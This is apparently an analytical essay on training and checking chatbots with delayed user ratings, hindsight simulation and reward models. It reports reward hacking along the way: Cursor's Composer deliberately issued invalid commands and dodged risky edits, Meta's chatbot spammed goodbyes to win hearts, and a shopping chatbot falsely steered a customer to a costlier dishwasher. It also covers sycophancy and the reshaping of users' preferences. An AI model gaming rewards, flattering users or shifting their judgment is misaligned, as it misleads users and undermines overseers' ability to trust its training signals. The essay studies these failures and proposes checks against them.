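
### Beyond televisions

Participants in this study gave their second rating, the one made in hindsight, about a minute after their decision. Half finished the whole session, which paid $1.10, in under five minutes, and none of them spent their own money or lived with a disappointing television. The study therefore shows that knowing the outcome changes people's judgment, but it provides little evidence about what a week's wait would add or how much participants would forget in that time.

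The shop also made the chatbot's dishonesty unusually rewarding, because its customers had no other source of information, while real shoppers can check a product page or read reviews. The simulator had little to predict, since it could look up in a list whether a television had 8K resolution. Simulating what happens after someone is advised to confront a sister or leave a job is much harder, because the result depends on the sister or on the job market. A language model that tends to take the user's side may also predict that the sister will end up agreeing with the user.

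Hiding the conversation from the simulator doesn't help when the simulator and the chatbot make the same mistake. One participant in the BITE study repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to her colleagues, then learned that the policy had been repealed. A simulator trained on the same outdated text would predict a good outcome, and the chatbot would be rewarded for the error. Using the chatbot's own model as the simulator did little harm in the shop, where the facts were on a list, but it would be a poor choice in a case like this.

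Most buyers also learn only about the product they bought. In the researchers' example of a failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot claimed that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. By the researchers' measure, this purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer got the right racks and has no reason to complain. When Liang and colleagues let the evaluator learn about all three options, the ratings tracked true utility more closely. No real shopper gets that much information, so late surveys of real people will miss overpricing too, unless the company checks prices separately.

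The evaluator used in training was a model. To check it, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority chose the same shop as the model in all ten. If the true rate of agreement were only 74%, ten matches out of ten would still happen about one time in twenty, and a majority vote hides how much individuals disagree. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from high-school biology, where language models had only a limited ability to reproduce learners' ratings of feedback, for groups or individuals. Some of that gap may come from inconsistency in the learners' own ratings. Still, the result is what one would expect if models can stand in for people when a fact settles the matter, but much less well when the judgment depends on who is judging.

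### Collecting ten thousand real answers

Delayed surveys of real users avoid the simulator's errors, but a company has to collect enough answers. At Google's 2% response rate, it would have to send 500,000 invitations to get 10,000 single ratings.

Comparisons require more ratings. A simulated customer can visit two shops and judge both, but a real shopper who buys one pair of headphones never finds out how the other advice would have turned out. The company has to match her rating with someone else's, and it learns nothing when the two are equal. The table assumes that a quarter of the pairs tie and that three in ten people acted on the advice.

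| What the company wants | Answers it needs | Invitations at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 single ratings | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| 10,000 single ratings from people who acted | 33,000 | 1.7 million |
| 10,000 untied pairs | 27,000 | 1.3 million |
| 10,000 untied pairs from people who acted | 89,000 | 4.4 million |

Pairing also means comparing people who asked different questions. A shopper with a new laptop may be happier than one with an old laptop even if both got equally good advice. A company would do better to train on single ratings, with a model that predicts the chance of a good rating.

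Ten thousand answers may be enough for three kinds of consultancy with tidy lists of features, but a general chatbot needs many more. The experiment in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) used 200,000 training prompts on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, and simulated human choices with a model trained on real ones. Collecting one late rating for each of those prompts would require 10 million invitations. A service with hundreds of millions of weekly users could send that many, but one with a million users would have to invite each user ten times.

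Late ratings are also easily outnumbered. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* notes that recommender researchers still struggle to align sparse satisfaction answers with the behavioural data that dominates training. A chatbot company that mixed 10,000 late ratings with millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have the same problem, and would have to weight the late ratings separately.

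### What happens when a chatbot trains on its users

Nobody has reported training a chatbot on delayed survey answers, but companies have trained chatbots on users' quick reactions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) lists the signals researchers have drawn from live conversations, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written comments, the length of users' replies and the mood of their next message. All of these come during the conversation or soon after.

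Meta's experiment is the largest with published details. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that people can leave on a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of replies get one. Meta trained its reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, so it must have drawn on something like 100 million replies. It then added the predicted chance of a heart to rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried two weights for the heart prediction.

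| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often leave a heart to end a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The 28% gain was also small in absolute terms, from 1 heart per 1,000 replies to 1.28.

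Late answers would have prevented some of this, because few people would remember a cheerful goodbye a week later. But a reward model trained on late answers can go wrong in the same way. While the chatbot is being trained, the reward model scores conversations that nobody has acted on yet, so it has to infer the outcome from the text. Suppose shoppers with simple needs have short conversations and are usually happy with what they buy. The reward model may then learn to prefer short answers, and the chatbot will stop asking what sort of laptop the shopper has.

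The same weakness applies in principle to hindsight simulation with PPO, which also uses a reward model. It did no visible harm in the shop, where PPO and DPO both reached a true utility of 0.18. But with standard training, PPO did worse than DPO (−0.71 versus −0.51), which suggests that optimizing harder for a bad signal does more damage.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding assistant Composer on what users do with the code it writes. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which the company published in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Programmers usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour, and Cursor can see whether the edit stays in the code, so it quickly gets something close to a judgment made in hindsight. In A/B tests, 2.28% more edits survived and dissatisfied follow-up messages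 fell by 3.13%.

Composer still found ways around the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users, who have work to finish, and that each one serves as a bug report. That is plausible for code, where faults tend to show. But a shopper who returns her headphones without complaint gives the company no such report, and someone who followed bad advice about a friend may never learn that it was bad.

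### Which reply earned the answer

Suppose the shopper's conversation had five replies. The chatbot asked about her budget, listed three pairs, wrongly assured her that one would work with her laptop, compared battery life, and wished her a good day. A week later, she gives the conversation the lowest rating. If the company trains on that rating without adjusting it, it discourages all five replies, although only one did harm. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

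*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem in language models, describes methods that remove or replace one turn and measure how the result changes. In the shopper's case, a simulator could replace the third reply with an admission that the chatbot doesn't know. If she then buys nothing, the score rises from −1 to 0, so the method assigns all the blame to the third reply. Replacing the comparison of battery life doesn't change the score, so the method assigns no blame to that reply. A company can do this only in simulation because it can't rerun the original conversation with the real shopper.

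A conversation soon has too many possible variants to try them all. With four possible versions of each reply, a conversation of five replies has 4⁵ = 1,024 variants, and one of ten has more than a million. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support, avoids this problem by combining each reply's score with the total of the scores that follow it, so that a reply gets some credit for how the conversation went afterward. This works if the company can score individual replies, but a late survey gives it only one score for the whole conversation.

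*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) used a language model to divide one rating of a session among its turns, then trained a dialogue system on the shares. People preferred the resulting conversations to those from earlier ways of dividing the rating. With a late rating, though, the transcript doesn't show that the headphones lost their connection, so the model may attribute a low score to the curt reply about battery life instead of the confident, false one. The company can solve much of this problem by adding a question for the shopper, such as "Which part of the advice turned out to be wrong?" That would probably help more than a better algorithm.

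How a purchase turns out depends partly on things outside the conversation. The shopper may have read reviews or asked a friend, and a good pair of headphones may arrive broken. Such bad luck evens out over many answers, but a real purchase has only one outcome, while a simulator can generate twenty for the same conversation and average them.

### Answers about a model that has gone

If Cursor waited a week for each judgment, it could release up to 33 newer versions of Composer before the judgment arrived. Jackson and colleagues want to train on the responses of people using the current version, because training on an older version's data raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They expect the problem to grow as assistants take on longer tasks and people check in every few hours. They also expect feedback to become rarer but "crisper", because people will be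 judging finished work.

For a general chatbot the timing is easier. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. A company that spent two weeks inviting people, one week waiting for outcomes and two weeks on training and testing would be halfway to the next update. Survey answers about a career move six months ago would concern a model two or three updates old. They can still be useful, because a false claim about headphones is just as false when a newer model makes it, but they are less useful for judging a style of response that the older model never produced.

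Recommender researchers have a method for learning before the late result is in. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, worked on podcast recommendations at Spotify, which wants to know whether people who try a show will still be listening over the next 60 days. Spotify ranks shows by

chance that the user tries the show × expected days of listening in the next 60

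A show that 10% of people try and then play on 3 days scores 0.3. A show that 5% try and then play on 10 days scores 0.5, so it ranks higher. For a new show, however, Spotify had to wait 60 days to learn how many days people played it, and it used the same default number for every new show in the meantime.

The new method forecasts listening over the full period from listening on the first days, using a statistical model trained on older shows. It starts each new show's forecast from what is typical and revises it daily based on whether people come back. In a two-month A/B test, recommendations of new shows led to over 50% more days of listening per recommendation seen than under the old method. Across all shows the gain was 7%, though slightly fewer people tried the shows they saw.

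In simulations, ranking by whether people returned on the second day did badly and didn't improve with more data, so that single early signal could not replace the forecast. When the researchers removed what the model had learned from older shows, the forecast was no better than waiting. A chatbot company would therefore need a stock of past conversations with both early signals and late answers before it could make useful forecasts.

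The forecast would also be riskier for a chatbot, because a chatbot changes during training, while a podcast doesn't change overnight to win more listeners on its first day. If a thumbs-up counts as an early sign of a good late opinion, the chatbot will learn to get more thumbs-ups, and they will no longer predict late opinions as they did before. Spotify's target is also a form of engagement, which a company can log for everyone, while it can collect late opinions only from people who reply.

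### Consent to train

Training on real late answers needs more personal data than the other two uses. The company has to keep the conversation, the person's identity and the outcome together until the reply comes, then train a reward model on the conversation. Each of Meta's million examples contained up to ten turns of conversation. People may be willing to tell a company that its advice about a divorce went badly but not want the conversation in its training data, so the survey should ask for the two permissions separately. People who agree to both may differ from those who don't, which would add to the selection bias that nonresponse already causes.

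Simulation doesn't require conversations from real users. To check a release, a company needs only users' ratings and the version each of them used, so it can delete their other data once they reply to the survey.

### Holding answers back to judge a release

After withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI explained that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Delayed user surveys would provide some quantitative evidence for those decisions.

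A release check needs fewer answers than training does. To detect a difference of 0.1 points between the old and new versions, with ratings as spread out as in the shopping study, a company needs about 2,900 answers per version, or 290,000 invitations in all. That is a little over half of what 10,000 training ratings would take, but the company has to repeat the survey for every release. It can give the new version to a small share of users, ask them a week after they act on an answer, and widen the release if their ratings compare well with the old version's. A company that updates its chatbot every ten weeks has time for this, but one that updates every five hours could only do it as an occasional audit.

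Keeping the answers out of training makes the check harder to game, because the chatbot is never rewarded for passing. The check can still become less reliable if a team uses it to pick a winner. If a team tests 20 equally good versions and launches the one with the highest late rating, chance alone will make that version look about 0.05 points better than it is. The team should use the check to reject bad versions and confirm its final choice with fresh answers.

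Han and colleagues found that their reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts closely predicted the change in hearts across ten versions of the chatbot (a correlation of 0.95). They suggest using this score, alongside other checks, to stop releases that would make users less happy. But none of those ten versions had been trained on hearts. The version that kept saying goodbye scored highest on predicted hearts and received the most real ones, so it would have passed this check easily. Han and colleagues add that very long-term signals, such as whether people stay, are much harder to predict this way.

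If a company can collect only a few thousand late answers, it should use them for the release check before training on any. The same answers can also test a simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts that 90% of people who follow the chatbot's advice will be satisfied, whether the advice is about shopping or quarrels. If the late survey finds 85% for shopping and 55% for quarrels, the company can train on simulated shopping conversations and leave out quarrels until it has a better way to predict satisfaction with that advice.

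## Checking whether the later judgment is the better one

A company that uses late answers to approve a release or correct a simulator treats them as the truth about its product. This is often reasonable, as with the shopper's answer after she has tried the headphones with her laptop. But a late judgment deserves more weight only when the person is better placed to judge, because she has seen the outcome or an impulse has passed.

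For some experiences the early judgment is the better one. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, distinguish how good or bad an experience feels at the time from how good or bad people remember it being, and note that memories contain systematic errors. For a comedy clip, a rating given a week later is at best a less accurate version of the first one.

### Memory neglects length

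Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt, but less. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and more. Among the 21 whose discomfort had clearly eased at the end, 17 chose it.

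The researchers attribute this to people judging a past episode mainly by its worst and last moments and giving little weight to how long it lasted. Pleasant experiences follow a similar pattern. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed people pleasant and unpleasant film clips in two versions, one three times as long as the other. Length had little effect on the overall ratings.

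Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a hospital trial with 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. For a random half of the patients, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its final moments less painful. These patients reported less pain at the end than the others (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later remembered less discomfort overall (4.4 against 4.9). Across all patients, remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with the average pain reported during the procedure but at only 0.10 with its length. Memory therefore reflected average pain fairly well but total pain poorly.

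That is a serious weakness in a survey about overuse, where the harm comes from how long people spend. The table shows a viewer's enjoyment, from 0 to 10, of each ten minutes of short videos on two invented evenings.

| Evening | Enjoyment in each ten minutes | Length | Average enjoyment | Average of best and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early | 6, 8, 7 | 30 minutes | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Scrolls on | 6, 8, 7, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 90 minutes | 4.9 | 8.0 |

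If the viewer remembers only the best and last moments, she will rate the second evening higher a week later, even though it added fifty dull minutes. The colonoscopy results suggest that average enjoyment would also affect her rating, so the dull minutes would probably lower it somewhat. But a company that trained on such ratings could still learn to save a good video for the end of a long session.

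None of these experiments involved scrolling through a feed, and Kahneman and colleagues expect length to matter more when an episode lasts much longer than people expected. A viewer who meant to stop at midnight and went on until two may therefore remember very well how long they watched. Kahneman and colleagues also found that most students could say which trial had been longer but didn't use that knowledge when they chose. A company can remind people of the length by asking, for example, "On Tuesday you watched for an hour and a half. Was it worth the time?"

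A company can check for this problem by comparing late ratings with its own logs. If the ratings rise and fall with the quality of the last video and hardly change with the length of the session, people are rating the end of the session.

Return visits can't show whether the later judgment is better than the one made in the moment. In the colonoscopy trial, the pain that patients reported during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they came back for another over the next five years or so, but their memories did. Of those who had ranked the procedure the worst in a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who had ranked it the least bad. If people decide whether to return by consulting the same faulty memory, its errors may affect both a survey and the retention it predicts.

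### Standing by one's own choice

A shopper who rates advice she followed is also rating her own decision, and she may not want to think she chose badly. The cold-water experiment provides some indirect evidence of this. After choosing, the students compared the two trials, and their answers fitted their choices better than the facts. On average they rated the long trial as less uncomfortable overall and less cold at its coldest, although the coldest water was equally cold in both. Six of them thought the long trial was the shorter one.

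This doesn't prove that the students were defending their choice. They may have chosen the trial they already remembered as easier, which is how Kahneman and colleagues read the results. In either case, a factual error that favours the option the person chose is a warning sign. A company can ask customers what they paid and check their answers against the receipts. If those who kept the headphones remember a lower price than they paid, and those who returned them don't, the company should suspect that the ratings are biased in the same direction.

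People's bias toward defending their own choices would inflate late ratings of advice they followed. A fall in late ratings is therefore more convincing than a rise, because people who lower their rating are admitting that they made a mistake.

### When the conversation changes the judge

Kahneman's students misjudged an experience that had not changed their values. A conversation can also change the beliefs or values people later use to judge it. Developers usually assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what can happen when preferences change.

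In one of their examples, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if the system shows him some anyway, he comes to believe them and wants more. He scores each exposure at −100 before he believes the theories and at +100 afterwards. If leaving him alone counts as 0, showing him the theories is the worse choice by his earlier scores and the better one by his later scores.

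| Whose judgment counts | One exposure | Three exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is just before each exposure | −100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +300 |

A system trained on Bob's final opinion would convert him immediately, even if it looked only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "carte blanche" for influence because it ignores the objections he had before he was converted. A delayed survey is open to the same criticism, since the product has had time to change the person answering.

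Returning to in-the-moment ratings would not remove the problem. In the table, Bob's ratings at each moment also favour exposure by the third moment. A user reads the whole answer before pressing thumbs-up, so any flattery or false confidence in it has already had its effect. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare standard RLHF to judging by the final self, and they regard sycophancy as the kind of behaviour to expect from it.

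Waiting longer gives a system more opportunities to change the person, but it also gives the consequences time to appear, as with clickbait and the shopper's headphones. Even so, Bob may come across nothing in an ordinary week that contradicts a conspiracy theory, and the Claude users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated those conversations favourably.

Asking people in advance what they want can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it. They compare eight ways of deciding whose judgment counts, and each either permits harmful influence or rules out too much. The most cautious accepts a system only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system,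 and in another example only doing nothing passes. These toy examples show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

A company can still look for signs that its product is changing the standards its users judge by. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person would have changed without the system, which a holdout group can roughly estimate. Suppose a company gives a chatbot to one random group for three months, withholds it from another, and then asks both to rate the same twenty sample answers, some flattering or false. If the users rate the flattering answers higher than the holdout group does, the chatbot has shifted their standards. Their later ratings of their own conversations would then be too generous, even if they remembered those conversations perfectly.

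### Glad whichever way it went

Bob's later approval is easy to dismiss because it rests on false beliefs. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) argues that even reasonable, well-informed later approval does not always show that the choice was right.

She begins with a choice between working on a paper and going to a film. She predicts that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. This reasoning seems sound, but a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can also predict that she will love the child and be glad to have had it. Her later gladness would be reasonable, and she would still do better to wait.

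Harman argues that later gladness is useful only when it indicates which choice was best. A better-informed future self may be an authority on facts, because the facts don't change in the meantime. But what people can reasonably prefer does change, partly because they come to love particular people. The mother's love justifies her preference afterwards, but it couldn't justify her decision because it didn't exist when she made it.

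This problem will often arise when a chatbot advises on careers, moves and relationships. Suppose it advises some people to move to another city and others in the same position to stay. A year later, 85% of each group are glad, because those who moved have made friends there and those who stayed have kept theirs. Both kinds of advice would score equally well in a survey, so the results wouldn't help in choosing between them.

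The sign of this failure is that people on both paths are equally glad, so a company can detect it only by surveying both groups. The survey would be more informative if the movers were glad and the stayers regretted staying. Harman considers a principle of that sort, that you should do what you would be glad to have done and would regret not doing. Her cases don't refute it, though she thinks they give reason to worry about it too.

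### Satisfied with a falsehood

Some late answers are honest and accurate about the person's experience but don't show whether the content was good. The viewer in YouTube's example who was satisfied with flat-earth content would probably give the same answer a week later, because a person can go a lifetime without doing anything that depends on the shape of the planet. YouTube also mentions a claim that orange juice can cure cancer. Someone who believes that may eventually learn otherwise, but long after a one-week survey.

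The company says surveys, likes and watch time "can be overruled" by its responsibilities to users and society. For health videos, it relies on certified experts such as doctors. After it began demoting borderline videos in 2019, the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

User surveys also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. For example, a navigation app might save drivers four minutes by sending them down a narrow street past a school. The drivers are satisfied that evening and a month later, and they are right about their own journeys, but neither survey reaches the residents, who can no longer cross the road safely.

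A company can't detect either fault from the ratings alone. To detect the first, it has to compare satisfaction with a separate judgment of accuracy. If viewers of false videos are as pleased as viewers of true ones, satisfaction is not evidence of truth on that subject. To detect the second, it has to measure the effect on outsiders, such as by counting cars on the street or surveying residents.

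### Five checks

A company can test for most of these failures by varying how it asks the questions and comparing the answers with other evidence. If a survey fails one of these checks, the company needs to fix it before anyone trains a model on the answers.

The company randomly assigns users to be surveyed on the same day, after a week or after a month. In the BITE study, an email determined when people gave their second rating. Gebreegziabher and colleagues report that participants attributed their changed opinions to checking outcomes and reconsidering their options rather than to time alone, but the researchers couldn't test that without random delays. If ratings of jokes and trivia fell as far as ratings of advice, that would count against the survey, since a joke has no later outcome to learn about. A continued fall in ratings of advice long after the outcomes were known would also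 be a bad sign.

The company can show the original exchange to a random half of the people it surveys after a week, and show the other half only its subject and date. If the two groups' ratings differ a lot, the people without the reminder were judging something they could hardly remember. Rereading the exchange can also persuade people again. To detect this, the company should compare ratings among people whose purchase or plan went badly. If those who see the confident answer again rate it higher, the ratings reflect how the answer is written, and the company should ask people how things turned out before showing them the answer.

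The company asks the same people the same question twice, three days apart, and keeps only those who say that nothing relevant happened in between. On a four-point scale with evenly spread answers, guessing would produce the same answer 25% of the time, so a match rate of 35% would be strong evidence that the answers are unreliable. A high match rate is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because people can misremember something consistently. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier group of colonoscopy patients who rated the procedure immediately and again a month later. The worst and last moments predicted their ratings, but the length of the procedure did not.

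One check is to compare the late ratings with an outcome the company can observe without asking for an opinion, such as whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, whether a policy was in force or whether a piece of code ran. The survey fails this check if late ratings distinguish good outcomes from bad ones no better than the thumbs-up did. If the late ratings matched the outcome perfectly, the survey would be unnecessary for that kind of advice, because the company could use the outcome directly.

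Researchers can compare users' later ratings with the judgments of people who know the subject. These reviewers read the conversation and learn the outcome, but don't see the user's rating. If users surveyed a week after their conversations prefer version A of a chatbot, but doctors find more dangerous mistakes in A than in B, the company should not launch A based on the survey.

Third parties are good at catching false claims, but they share some of the users' biases. Kahneman and colleagues report that doctors and nurses who judged patients' discomfort during colonoscopies also went by the worst and last moments and ignored the length. In another study, people read somebody else's discomfort scores, taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only added five more minutes of discomfort. For measuring how much time people lost,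 adding up the minutes is more reliable than asking any judge.

### Forgetting or learning?

Suppose a company's chatbot recommends products. Buyers who rate its advice the same day give it an average of 4.2 out of 5, and those who rate it a week later give it 3.6. The team that built the chatbot says people have forgotten how helpful it was, while the safety team says they have found out its advice was wrong.

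The company randomly assigns buyers to three groups, which rate the advice immediately, after a week with no reminder of the conversation, or after a week with the conversation on the screen. Staff then look up whether each item had the feature the buyer asked for. This check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and staff can do it for every buyer, including those asked on the first day. The feature is missing for 30% of buyers in each group.

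| Group | Item had the feature | Item lacked the feature | All buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at once | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Asked after a week, no reminder | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Asked after a week, with reminder | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.75 |

The safety team is mostly right. The reminder recovered 0.15 of the 0.6 points, so about a quarter of the fall came from forgetting. The other 0.45 points came entirely from the buyers whose item lacked the feature. They made up 30% of the group and rated the advice 1.5 points lower than similar buyers had on the first day (0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45).

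Forgetting also distorted the ratings more than the averages suggest. Without a reminder, satisfied buyers rated the advice lower and disappointed buyers rated it higher, so the gap between the two groups was 1.0 point instead of 1.5. A model trained on those answers would have a weaker signal for telling good advice from bad. The reminder didn't make the chatbot persuasive again, since disappointed buyers gave harsher ratings when they saw its false promise a second time. The company should therefore keep the late survey and show people the conversation.

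With 2,000 answers in each of the three groups, the estimate of 0.15 would be accurate to within about 0.07 points, if similar kinds of people replied in each group. At a 2% response rate, the company would have to send 300,000 invitations, about as many as it needs to check a single release.

Other results would have led to the opposite decision. If every buyer surveyed after a week without a reminder had given about 3.6, whether or not the item had the feature, and the reminder had brought all the ratings back to 4.2, the late survey would have measured only fading memory. The company would then have had no reason to prefer it to the first-day ratings, and neither set of ratings would have shown that three in ten buyers got the wrong item.
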